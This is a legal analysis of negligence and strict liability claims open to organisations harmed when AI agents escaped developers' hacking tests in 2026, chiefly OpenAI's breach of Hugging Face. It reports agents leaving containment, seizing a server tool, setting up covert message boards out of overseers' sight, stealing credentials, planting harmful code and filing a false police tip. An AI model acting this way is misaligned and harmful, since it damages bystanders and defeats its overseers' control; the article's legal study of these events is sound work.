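# Legal Recourse for Third Parties Harmed by an AI Developer's Escaped Agent

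## The escapes of 2026, the people harmed and the law they start from

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little human direction. Developers test these models before release, and some tests measure an agent's hacking ability by having it try to break into a mock network. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents under test had reached the open internet and broken into the computers of real organisations.

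An escaped agent is one that leaves the environment its developer meant to confine it to and acts on outside systems without the developer's instruction. Containment is the technical barriers, monitoring and staffing that should have kept it inside. The people and organisations it harms are third parties if they have no contract with the developer that governs the harm. To recover their losses, they have to turn to tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract), computer misuse statutes, an insurer or a public authority. The first suits are in California and include one by a nonprofit and one by the state itself. As far as public reports show, no court had ruled on the merits of such a claim by early December 2026.

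### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July an intruder got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials (passwords and keys) that its services use. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform, and was still working out whether the intruder had also reached any customer's or partner's data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

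The company's own monitoring had detected the intrusion. Its staff could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. They thought an attacker was running either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. The agents had been taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

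OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a later and fuller account of the harm. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a dataset that anyone could read. An OpenAI team had seen an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May, and this warning is relevant to whether OpenAI was careless.

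Hugging Face was the largest of several victims. In a notice first posted on 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. They used two of the accounts as a relay and a data store and only read the other two. An agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and kept it as a base for later attacks. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI also admitted its agents had turned a German wiki into a covert message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

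Hugging Face, the victim with the best-documented losses, has not brought a claim so far. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs, in which the company found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. When it published the report three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

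In the incident Anthropic judged most serious, the agent took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, an agent posted harmful code to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 machines. One machine belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent collected and used to get further in. The company was a bystander that nobody had chosen as a target, even a fictional one. The code also affected the owners of the other 14 machines. In the third incident, an agent broke into one company's web application.

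A fourth case, from January, came to light in August after Anthropic's first search had missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad, and that the company has notified everyone affected. The victim of the January incident received notice half a year or more after it happened.

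Irregular, an outside security firm, built the tests in all four Anthropic cases and was also involved in Meta's and Google's. Meta said that a configuration error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then hacked another company. Neither Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* nor the Associated Press's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) names the hacked company or reports its losses or how it learned of the hack.

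Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. The public learned of it in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes an exercise built around a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers concerned in late July. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google notified the three companies and said the break-ins had caused no damage. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information.

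That may well be right, but the claim comes from the party that would have to pay, and that party has not named the victims. Hugging Face is the only breached company in this group to have published its own account. Developers' statements can also overstate the danger. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observed in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones.

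The contractor's role complicates whom to sue. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. A victim can sue both the developer and Irregular, and each can then try to make the other pay the damages.

### Two public bodies

The agency Services Australia administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). Three other government systems may also have been open to it (Hollingworth, 2026,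 *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in angered the government more than the files did. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieces the dates together from press reports and OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face affair. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on the 11th. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. OpenAI has conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

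The Philadelphia case is smaller. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and the agent filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the submission in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The case is a borderline escape because Anthropic had sent the agent to live websites and it did not break out of anything, though it went further there than the company wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases that the company rates as having had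 minimal real-world impact. The police were still third parties, but they lost nothing to which a court could easily assign a monetary value.

Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, but Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two companies that Anthropic first reached all learned of theirs from the developer. Whether a victim can bring a claim may therefore depend on whether the company it would sue discloses the intrusion, and the law does little to require disclosure. California's main AI safety statute, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, a term that covers only death or bodily injury, a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not meet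 this threshold.

### Escapes, customers' agents and criminals

Press coverage tends to put three kinds of event under the heading of rogue AI, and a victim's legal position differs in each.

In an escape from testing, the developer and its contractor set the task, decided which safeguards to leave off and built the barriers. No user gave an instruction and no outsider interfered, so it is fairly easy to say whose agent did the damage. But some legal claims require a human being who intended the break-in, and finding one is much harder.

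When a customer's agent causes harm, the person or business that put it to work may have authorised what it did, may be liable for it, and has a contract with the developer. The one recent appellate ruling in this area came on 5 August, when a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity, an AI company, had violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when its agents covertly entered private customer accounts on Amazon. Those agents were acting for human users, as the Independent Tribune points out, so the ruling settles little about an agent that no user sent.

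When a criminal misuses a model, the obvious wrongdoer is the person who turned it on the victim. The usual difficulty is that this person cannot be found or cannot pay. The developer's defence is that it made a lawful product which somebody else abused. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, used this reasoning when a Senate hearing turned to the escapes. In remarks that Tucker reports, he said it would be wrong to punish people who had created something lawfully when a criminal then took it and changed it. This reasoning does not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody had taken the model. The confusion is understandable, since Hugging Face's own engineers first took the intrusion for the work of an attacker.

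### What it means to have no contract

Many disputes over software are contract disputes. When a customer loses data, the contract sets out what the supplier promised. It may also cap the damages the supplier owes or send the dispute to private arbitration instead of a court.

A third party has no contract with the developer, so it has neither the promises nor the limits a contract would set. OpenAI never promised Services Australia that it would keep its agents contained, so the agency has no agreed remedy and no agreed measure of its loss. But the agency also never accepted a cap or an arbitration clause, so it can sue in open court for everything it lost. What Anthropic and Irregular agreed about who bears the cost of an accident does not bind the companies broken into during their test.

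Some of the people harmed are harder to classify as third parties. The 53 ChatGPT users whose images leaked had accepted OpenAI's terms, and the company will probably invoke those terms. A breached business that also buys the developer's services is likely to face a dispute over whether its account terms cover a break-in unrelated to the account. The definition of a third party therefore excludes someone only if they have a contract with the developer that governs the harm.

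### What liability is for, and what a claimant must show

Liability aims to compensate victims and deter future harm. Compensation moves the losses off the victim. Deterrence puts them on whoever could have prevented the harm, so that a developer deciding how much to spend on containment counts other people's losses as well as its own. A damages award against the developer serves both aims, but other payments can serve only one. If Hugging Face's insurer paid for the clean-up and the matter ended there, Hugging Face would have its money, but OpenAI would have no new reason to be careful. A fine would give OpenAI that reason without compensating Hugging Face. In Philadelphia there was almost nothing to compensate, yet most people would want the next agent kept off the form. If the victim never finds out, as might have happened to the organisations in Anthropic's records, liability neither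 compensates the victim nor deters the developer.

Anyone who sues in tort generally has to prove three things. The defendant must have committed a wrong the law recognises, or carried on an activity for which it is liable regardless of care. That conduct must have caused the harm, and closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The harm must also be of a kind for which courts award damages. Hugging Face could easily prove factual causation, because OpenAI has published an account of what happened. OpenAI would probably dispute that it was careless, and that the cost of forensic work and rebuilding servers is recoverable when nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged. Philadelphia's police would struggle to show any loss.

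People connected to the organisation that suffered the break-in may also have claims. The Independent Tribune lists the organisation's employees, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders if the company's value fell. Some of them might sue the breached company, making it a defendant as well as a victim. Under a new California statute, Assembly Bill 316, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology itself. The defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility.

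Criminal law looks less promising. In a report by the news agency AFP that eNCA published, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the view that a prosecution would probably fail, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. Civil claims carry a lower burden of proof. The main routes to payment, or to pressure on the developer, are these:

- Negligence makes the developer pay if it failed to take reasonable care.
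- Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was, as courts already require of people who use explosives.
- Vicarious liability would treat the agent somewhat like an employee, for whose wrongs an employer answers, while products liability would treat it as a defective product.
- Computer misuse statutes let some victims of unauthorised access sue, though several of them ask what the defendant knew or intended.
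- Insurance and compensation funds can pay a victim before anyone has proved fault.
- Public authorities can investigate, fine or sue a developer, and some proposals would rely on them while limiting private suits.

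## Negligence: the developer pays if it was careless

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused a foreseeable harm of a kind for which courts award damages. This is already the law in every US state and covers any activity that puts other people at foreseeable risk, so the victim of an escaped agent can rely on it without an AI statute. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today and wants courts to build on it.

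Most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace or supplement negligence with strict liability, products liability or vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, points out that most of their proposals predate today's general-purpose models. These models can go wrong in more ways than a system that only drives a car, and a broad duty to take reasonable care can cover harms that nobody listed beforehand.

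### The case for negligence

The main advantage of negligence for escapes is that it covers more of them than products liability, which applies when a company sells or distributes something. OpenAI had not sold or released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and did not intend to. Products liability has the same gap when a thief steals a model that its developer failed to secure, or when a developer lends one to an outside tester without checking who they are. Negligence covers all of these cases because the duty comes from creating a risk, whether or not there was a sale.

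Ramakrishnan also values negligence because it lets a court weigh a model's benefits. A developer collects only part of the good its models do. When a chatbot helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis, for example, most of the gain goes to the patient. If the developer had to pay for every harm, however careful it was, it would hold back useful functions. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that pays whenever someone misuses the answer will make the model refuse too often, but it has much less reason to do so if it pays only when it was wrong to give the answer.

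This argument is weaker for an escape than for a release. Hacking tests have public value because developers learn from them what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it, but a developer can learn the same things from a well-contained test as from a poorly contained one.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also at Yale, give a different argument for negligence in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Because software lacks the kind of intentions that courts look for in a thief or a fraudster, they would hold the people who design and use AI to an objective standard of care. On this view, a court would decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care over the risk its agents posed, without needing to decide what the agents were trying to do at Hugging Face.

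### Duty

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people with whom it has no contract. Two years before the Hugging Face breach, they described a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the containment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

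The worm damages property, which the ordinary duty of care protects. But much of what Hugging Face suffered was intrusion and the cost of dealing with it, and the duty does not cover most purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives that company no remedy. He relies on *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee whose mass emails to its staff had not damaged or slowed its computers. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI's agents did far more than send emails. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, and it had to rebuild machines.

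To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a new duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. For break-ins, courts would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define the duty. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. OpenAI had seen its agents getting forbidden internet access weeks before the breach, and it had made those agents, whereas the bank had only hired its employee. The analogy is good, but a court would have to extend the law to adopt it.

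Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty if liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. California's Supreme Court did so in 2023 for employers whose workers carried COVID-19 home to their families. That argument would be harder to make for hacking tests, because only a few companies run them on this scale.

### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would have taken in its position. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known way of working this out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Call the burden of a precaution B, the probability of harm without it P, and the size of the loss L. It is careless to leave out the precaution if

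B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The exact comparison is then between B and the reduction in P, multiplied by L.

Suppose that stopping a test for a week would cost a developer $500,000, that a break-in at another company would cause $20 million in losses, and that stopping would remove the risk entirely. If the chance of a break-in is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the developer may carry on. Then it learns that agents have taken over a server inside the test environment, and a realistic estimate of the chance rises to one in 20. The expected loss is now $1 million, so carrying on is careless. These figures are invented, but they show why warnings matter so much in a negligence case. Here, the warning raised the estimated chance of a break-in 50-fold without changing the cost of stopping.

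For a test run, each precaution needs its own calculation. Leaving a model's usual safeguards on has a high B, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do without them. A monitor that watches the agents and alerts staff has a much lower B and need not affect the result. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the incident as unsafe, which suggests that OpenAI already had a workable monitor. The B of a pause includes any delay in gaining the safety knowledge that the test would have produced, which is one way a model's benefits enter the calculation.

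Jurors do not usually hear the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers and judges mainly use the formula to organise the argument. Nobody could have reliably estimated P for an event with so little history.

### The alleged warnings

Neither the nonprofit's suit in California nor the state's is for negligence, but their allegations about what OpenAI knew would be central to a negligence claim. The nonprofit is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), whose complaint Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report, so the two sides may disagree less about the events than about how OpenAI should have reacted. The main dates are these:

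- **26 May.** LASST alleges that by this date agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a software tool inside the test environment, which they had also turned into a message board. OpenAI reports that an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time.
- **26 June.** Agents allegedly seized administrator control of the tool. A security alert the next day led staff to the hacking test responsible, and by OpenAI's account the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
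- **5 July.** OpenAI took the tool offline after finding the takeover.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. LASST alleges that agents quickly built a new message board. OpenAI's report has agents back on the internet from 8 July and inside parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's staff spotted suspicious activity on 19 July and then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening.

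None of this has been proved in court. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" and describes the agents' communications as unexpected and their actions as unintended. On 5 and 6 July, besides switching the tool off and on again, it withdrew a shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes, restricted agents' requests, and reported the flaw to the tool's maker. The agents then got out through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI adds that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

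In early May, OpenAI would have had a good defence that its agents' behaviour was unexpected. By 7 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet and pass messages to one another, and had found that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI's leaders had not put this together, but that helps the company only a little, because courts judge a company by what it should have known and generally attribute to it what its employees learn at work. The repairs are better evidence of care. A jury would have to decide whether closing the known holes was enough, or whether a reasonable developer would have assumed there were others and kept the tests paused until someone had looked for them. On the public record the argument for waiting seems stronger, but no court has yet heard OpenAI's witnesses.

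Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks a negligence claim fails when current science cannot predict or prevent the behaviour that caused the harm, because the developer had no precaution it should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead can itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told a jury it had been unable to control a dangerous model would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which a developer had tried this defence. Developers sued over a model's dangerous behaviour have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

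### Evidence of reasonable care

A plaintiff can most obviously show what a reasonable developer would have done by looking at what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But there are few settled standards yet for containing agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which draws on an interview with Ryan Calo, points out that this makes negligence harder to prove.

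Courts do not treat industry custom as a complete defense, so OpenAI could still be negligent even if its containment was no worse than that of Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose agents also broke into real companies. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios on which to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still ruled against the owner because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Custom would matter more if courts adopted Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi's proposal to judge AI developers as professionals, since courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors do.

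Courts can also judge a developer's care against its own safety policy. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that it had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. Breaking its own policy does not automatically make a company negligent, because the policy may promise more care than the law requires, and companies would write vaguer policies if courts punished every lapse. But a written rule is good evidence that the company thought the precaution was worth taking. The improvements OpenAI announced after the breach are less useful to a claimant, because California, like most states, does not allow parties to use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence.

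Breach of a safety statute can be strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to have written safety protocols. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the RAISE Act's definition of critical harm includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

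The Hugging Face breach probably fell short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, though that description may seem to fit it. A court would probably conclude that California's legislature had disasters in mind, not a few days of intrusion at one company. SB 53 might still help a claimant indirectly, because a developer must publish its safety framework, which a claimant can compare with what the developer did. Complying with the statute would not by itself defeat a claim, since courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

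### Causation, foreseeability and damage

Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness, and not just its testing, led to the break-in. Whether it can do so depends on which decision it calls careless. If Hugging Face argues that OpenAI left the original flaws open too long, OpenAI can reply that it had closed them and that the agents used a different one. The link is direct if the careless decision was restarting the tests, because those agents would not have been running without the restart.

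Hugging Face might also trace the breach back to May through the model's training. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new message board had trained while the unintended message board and internet access were available. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also found that models had sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour.

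Links of this kind are hard to prove inside an opaque model, which Weil treats as another reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In an earlier shipping case, a captain had not turned back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before, and the court ordered full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

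The harm must also be foreseeable, which generally means that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. By its own account, OpenAI designed the controls on the test environment partly to stop uncontrolled connections to the outside, so it had foreseen that agents might attempt them, although it can fairly say that hundreds of cooperating agents were something new. The agents were also taking a hacking test, with instructions, as KQED put it, to hack but not to leave the building. Once such agents are on the internet, a break-in at another company is one of the more likely results. Assembly Bill 316 still allows OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed, because judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair.

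Finally, negligence, unlike some other torts, requires the claimant to have suffered a loss, so the Philadelphia police would probably get nothing. The rule against recovering pure economic loss may also prevent Hugging Face from claiming some of its costs.

### The victim's own security

OpenAI would probably argue that Hugging Face's security was partly to blame. It says the agents found publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, including 14 in one public dataset, and used them together with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems.

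In California this argument can reduce the damages but does not defeat the claim. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, so a claimant with $10 million in losses and 20 per cent of the fault recovers $8 million. Many other states bar a claimant whose share reaches or passes half, and a few bar anyone who was careless at all. The victim was also at fault in Hand's barge case. The court reduced the barge owner's recovery for its own loss because its bargee, the man who should have stayed aboard, had left the barge unattended during working hours.

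Hugging Face was monitoring its systems and caught the intruder itself. The leaked credentials belonged to users, though a jury might expect a platform of that size to search for leaked keys and cancel them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored on the company's own internal systems and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI will struggle to persuade jurors that Hugging Face should have kept out agents that OpenAI could not keep out of its own systems.

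The defence could be a bigger problem for a small victim with no security staff, such as the German wiki. But a victim only has to take reasonable care for itself, which need not include preparing for a laboratory's most capable hacking model.

### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

Hugging Face would have an unusually good record to work from because OpenAI published so much. The three companies that Google's model broke into have far less, and may know that an agent got in but very little about why.

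The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") helps claimants in this position by allowing a jury to infer carelessness from the accident alone. The classic example is a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Traditionally, the claimant must show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the accident. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without access to the underlying data.

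Ramakrishnan thinks that asking about control does little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones. But the question is more useful for escapes than for chatbots, because OpenAI ran the model, the servers and the test, and no user was involved. A contractor like Irregular makes it less clear who had control. The other requirement is harder to meet because escapes are so new that a court can hardly say what ordinarily causes them.

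He therefore proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine, modelled on an existing doctrine in products liability. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could reach the jury, and win, without other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety, or conduct contrary to the developer's specific intentions. Breaking into Hugging Face fits all three definitions. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which helps it deny that it intended any harm but would also help a claimant show a malfunction.

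The doctrine needs some adjustment for tests. Ramakrishnan's main examples are chatbots that encourage a user's suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions, where the behaviour suggests that the developer tested the model badly or released it knowing the risk. Developers run hacking tests partly to discover bad behaviour, so an agent's attempt to break out does not show that anyone was careless, although an escape that reaches a stranger's computers does suggest carelessness. The inference should therefore be that the developer was careless in containing the agent, not in building the model.

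Some scholars prefer rules that require proof of fault because claimants then have to uncover what went wrong inside the company, and the public learns from it. Ramakrishnan accepts that his doctrine, which is so far only a proposal, would weaken this effect somewhat. But he thinks it unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit, and he expects claimants to keep investigating because proof of serious wrongdoing raises the damages.

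### Whether juries can judge frontier engineering

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, argued that negligence trials over AI would become costly contests about obscure engineering failures. The worry is greater for frontier models, the most advanced ones, which even their developers do not fully understand. Ramakrishnan replies that jurors seldom need to understand how the machine works inside, just as they don't have to explain a driver's brain in cases about human error. In car cases they consider the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions and the accident record.

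The facts of the Hugging Face breach mostly support him. Jurors would have to decide whether it was reasonable to leave a test running on 27 June and to restart testing on 7 July. Those are management decisions, and juries already judge similar decisions by hospitals and factories. Meta's case, in which the company blames a contractor's configuration error, may be even simpler.

Jurors would find it harder to judge whether OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were technically adequate. They would need expert witnesses, whom Ramakrishnan expects to be scarce. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and some probably still hold shares in them. Independent testers depend on the developers for access. Ramakrishnan suggests using the malfunction doctrine partly because of this shortage.

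Jurors who know that the agents broke into Hugging Face are likely to overestimate how probable this looked on 7 July, which inflates P in Hand's formula. Better experts would not solve this hindsight problem. Dated records of what staff knew are the best way to correct it, but in OpenAI's case they may also be the best evidence against the company.

Juries would find an escape that came without warning the hardest to judge. A developer might have cut its test off from the internet, watched its agents closely, and never known one to escape, then lost one through a flaw that no engineer had discovered. Experts would disagree about whether it could have done more, and a jury might well find that it had taken reasonable care. The company whose servers the agent broke into would then recover nothing in negligence, even if its losses were as large as Hugging Face's.

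## Strict liability: the developer pays however careful it was

Under strict liability, a company whose agent escaped despite careful containment would still pay for the damage. The victim would have to prove that the agent caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that they call abnormally dangerous or, in older cases, ultrahazardous. Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that AI companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Keith Porcaro, Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson would all extend strict liability to AI, but they differ on which activities it should cover and who should be liable.

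### Who would pay, and for what

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, makes the broadest proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers report that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Porcaro argues that advanced AI therefore creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

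He would apply strict liability to both testing and use, and suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full sum from either, and the two would divide it between themselves. OpenAI was both host and user in the Hugging Face breach, so it would pay alone. If a retailer's agent ran on a cloud company's servers and broke into a supplier, the supplier could sue either company. A developer that published a model for anyone to download, but neither hosted nor used it, would apparently owe nothing.

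Weil would hold developers strictly liable, however careful they were. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and would add punitive damages to deal with catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* would apply strict liability to systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Because the rule would cover training, it could apply to a model before its release. Weil accepts that this would be a significant extension of existing law.

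Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability mainly because negligence trials are too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, checking for established safety practices without questioning the decision to build the system. He also thinks third parties need strict liability most. A customer harmed by a model can switch to a competitor, but Services Australia had no commercial role in OpenAI's tests and so had no business to withdraw.

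Henson (2024), a law professor at the University of Missouri when she wrote *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would apply strict liability more selectively, only to some uses of AI and only when they harm people, land or property. Her main example is software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, which was less likely to pick Black patients even when they were sicker than white ones. She is less clear about who should pay. She treats the doctors' use of the software as the dangerous activity, but also writes of its makers' liability.

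### From a flooded mine to a pet tiger

The doctrine comes from an English case about an escape. In 1860, water from a new reservoir in Lancashire broke through disused mine shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. John Rylands, the mill owner who had ordered the reservoir, had not been careless himself, but his contractors had found the shafts and failed to seal them properly. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made him pay anyway. Mr Justice Blackburn, in the court below, had said that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural".

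*Rylands* resembles the case of an escaped agent, especially since both involve contractors. Meta blames a configuration error by Irregular, but under the *Rylands* rule that error would not excuse Meta from paying the victim.

But the victims of 2026 could not simply rely on *Rylands*. English courts now apply the rule only to exceptionally dangerous uses of land that damage someone else's land. Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994, so Services Australia cannot use it there.

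American courts developed the idea further, especially in cases about explosives. California's Supreme Court held a defendant liable for blasting in San Francisco in *Colton v. Onderdonk* (1886). A blasting crew cannot be sure where all the rock will land, however carefully it sets its charges. New York judges had reached a similar result before *Rylands*. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist who came down in a vegetable garden had to pay for the damage done by the crowd that rushed in after him, as well as for his own.

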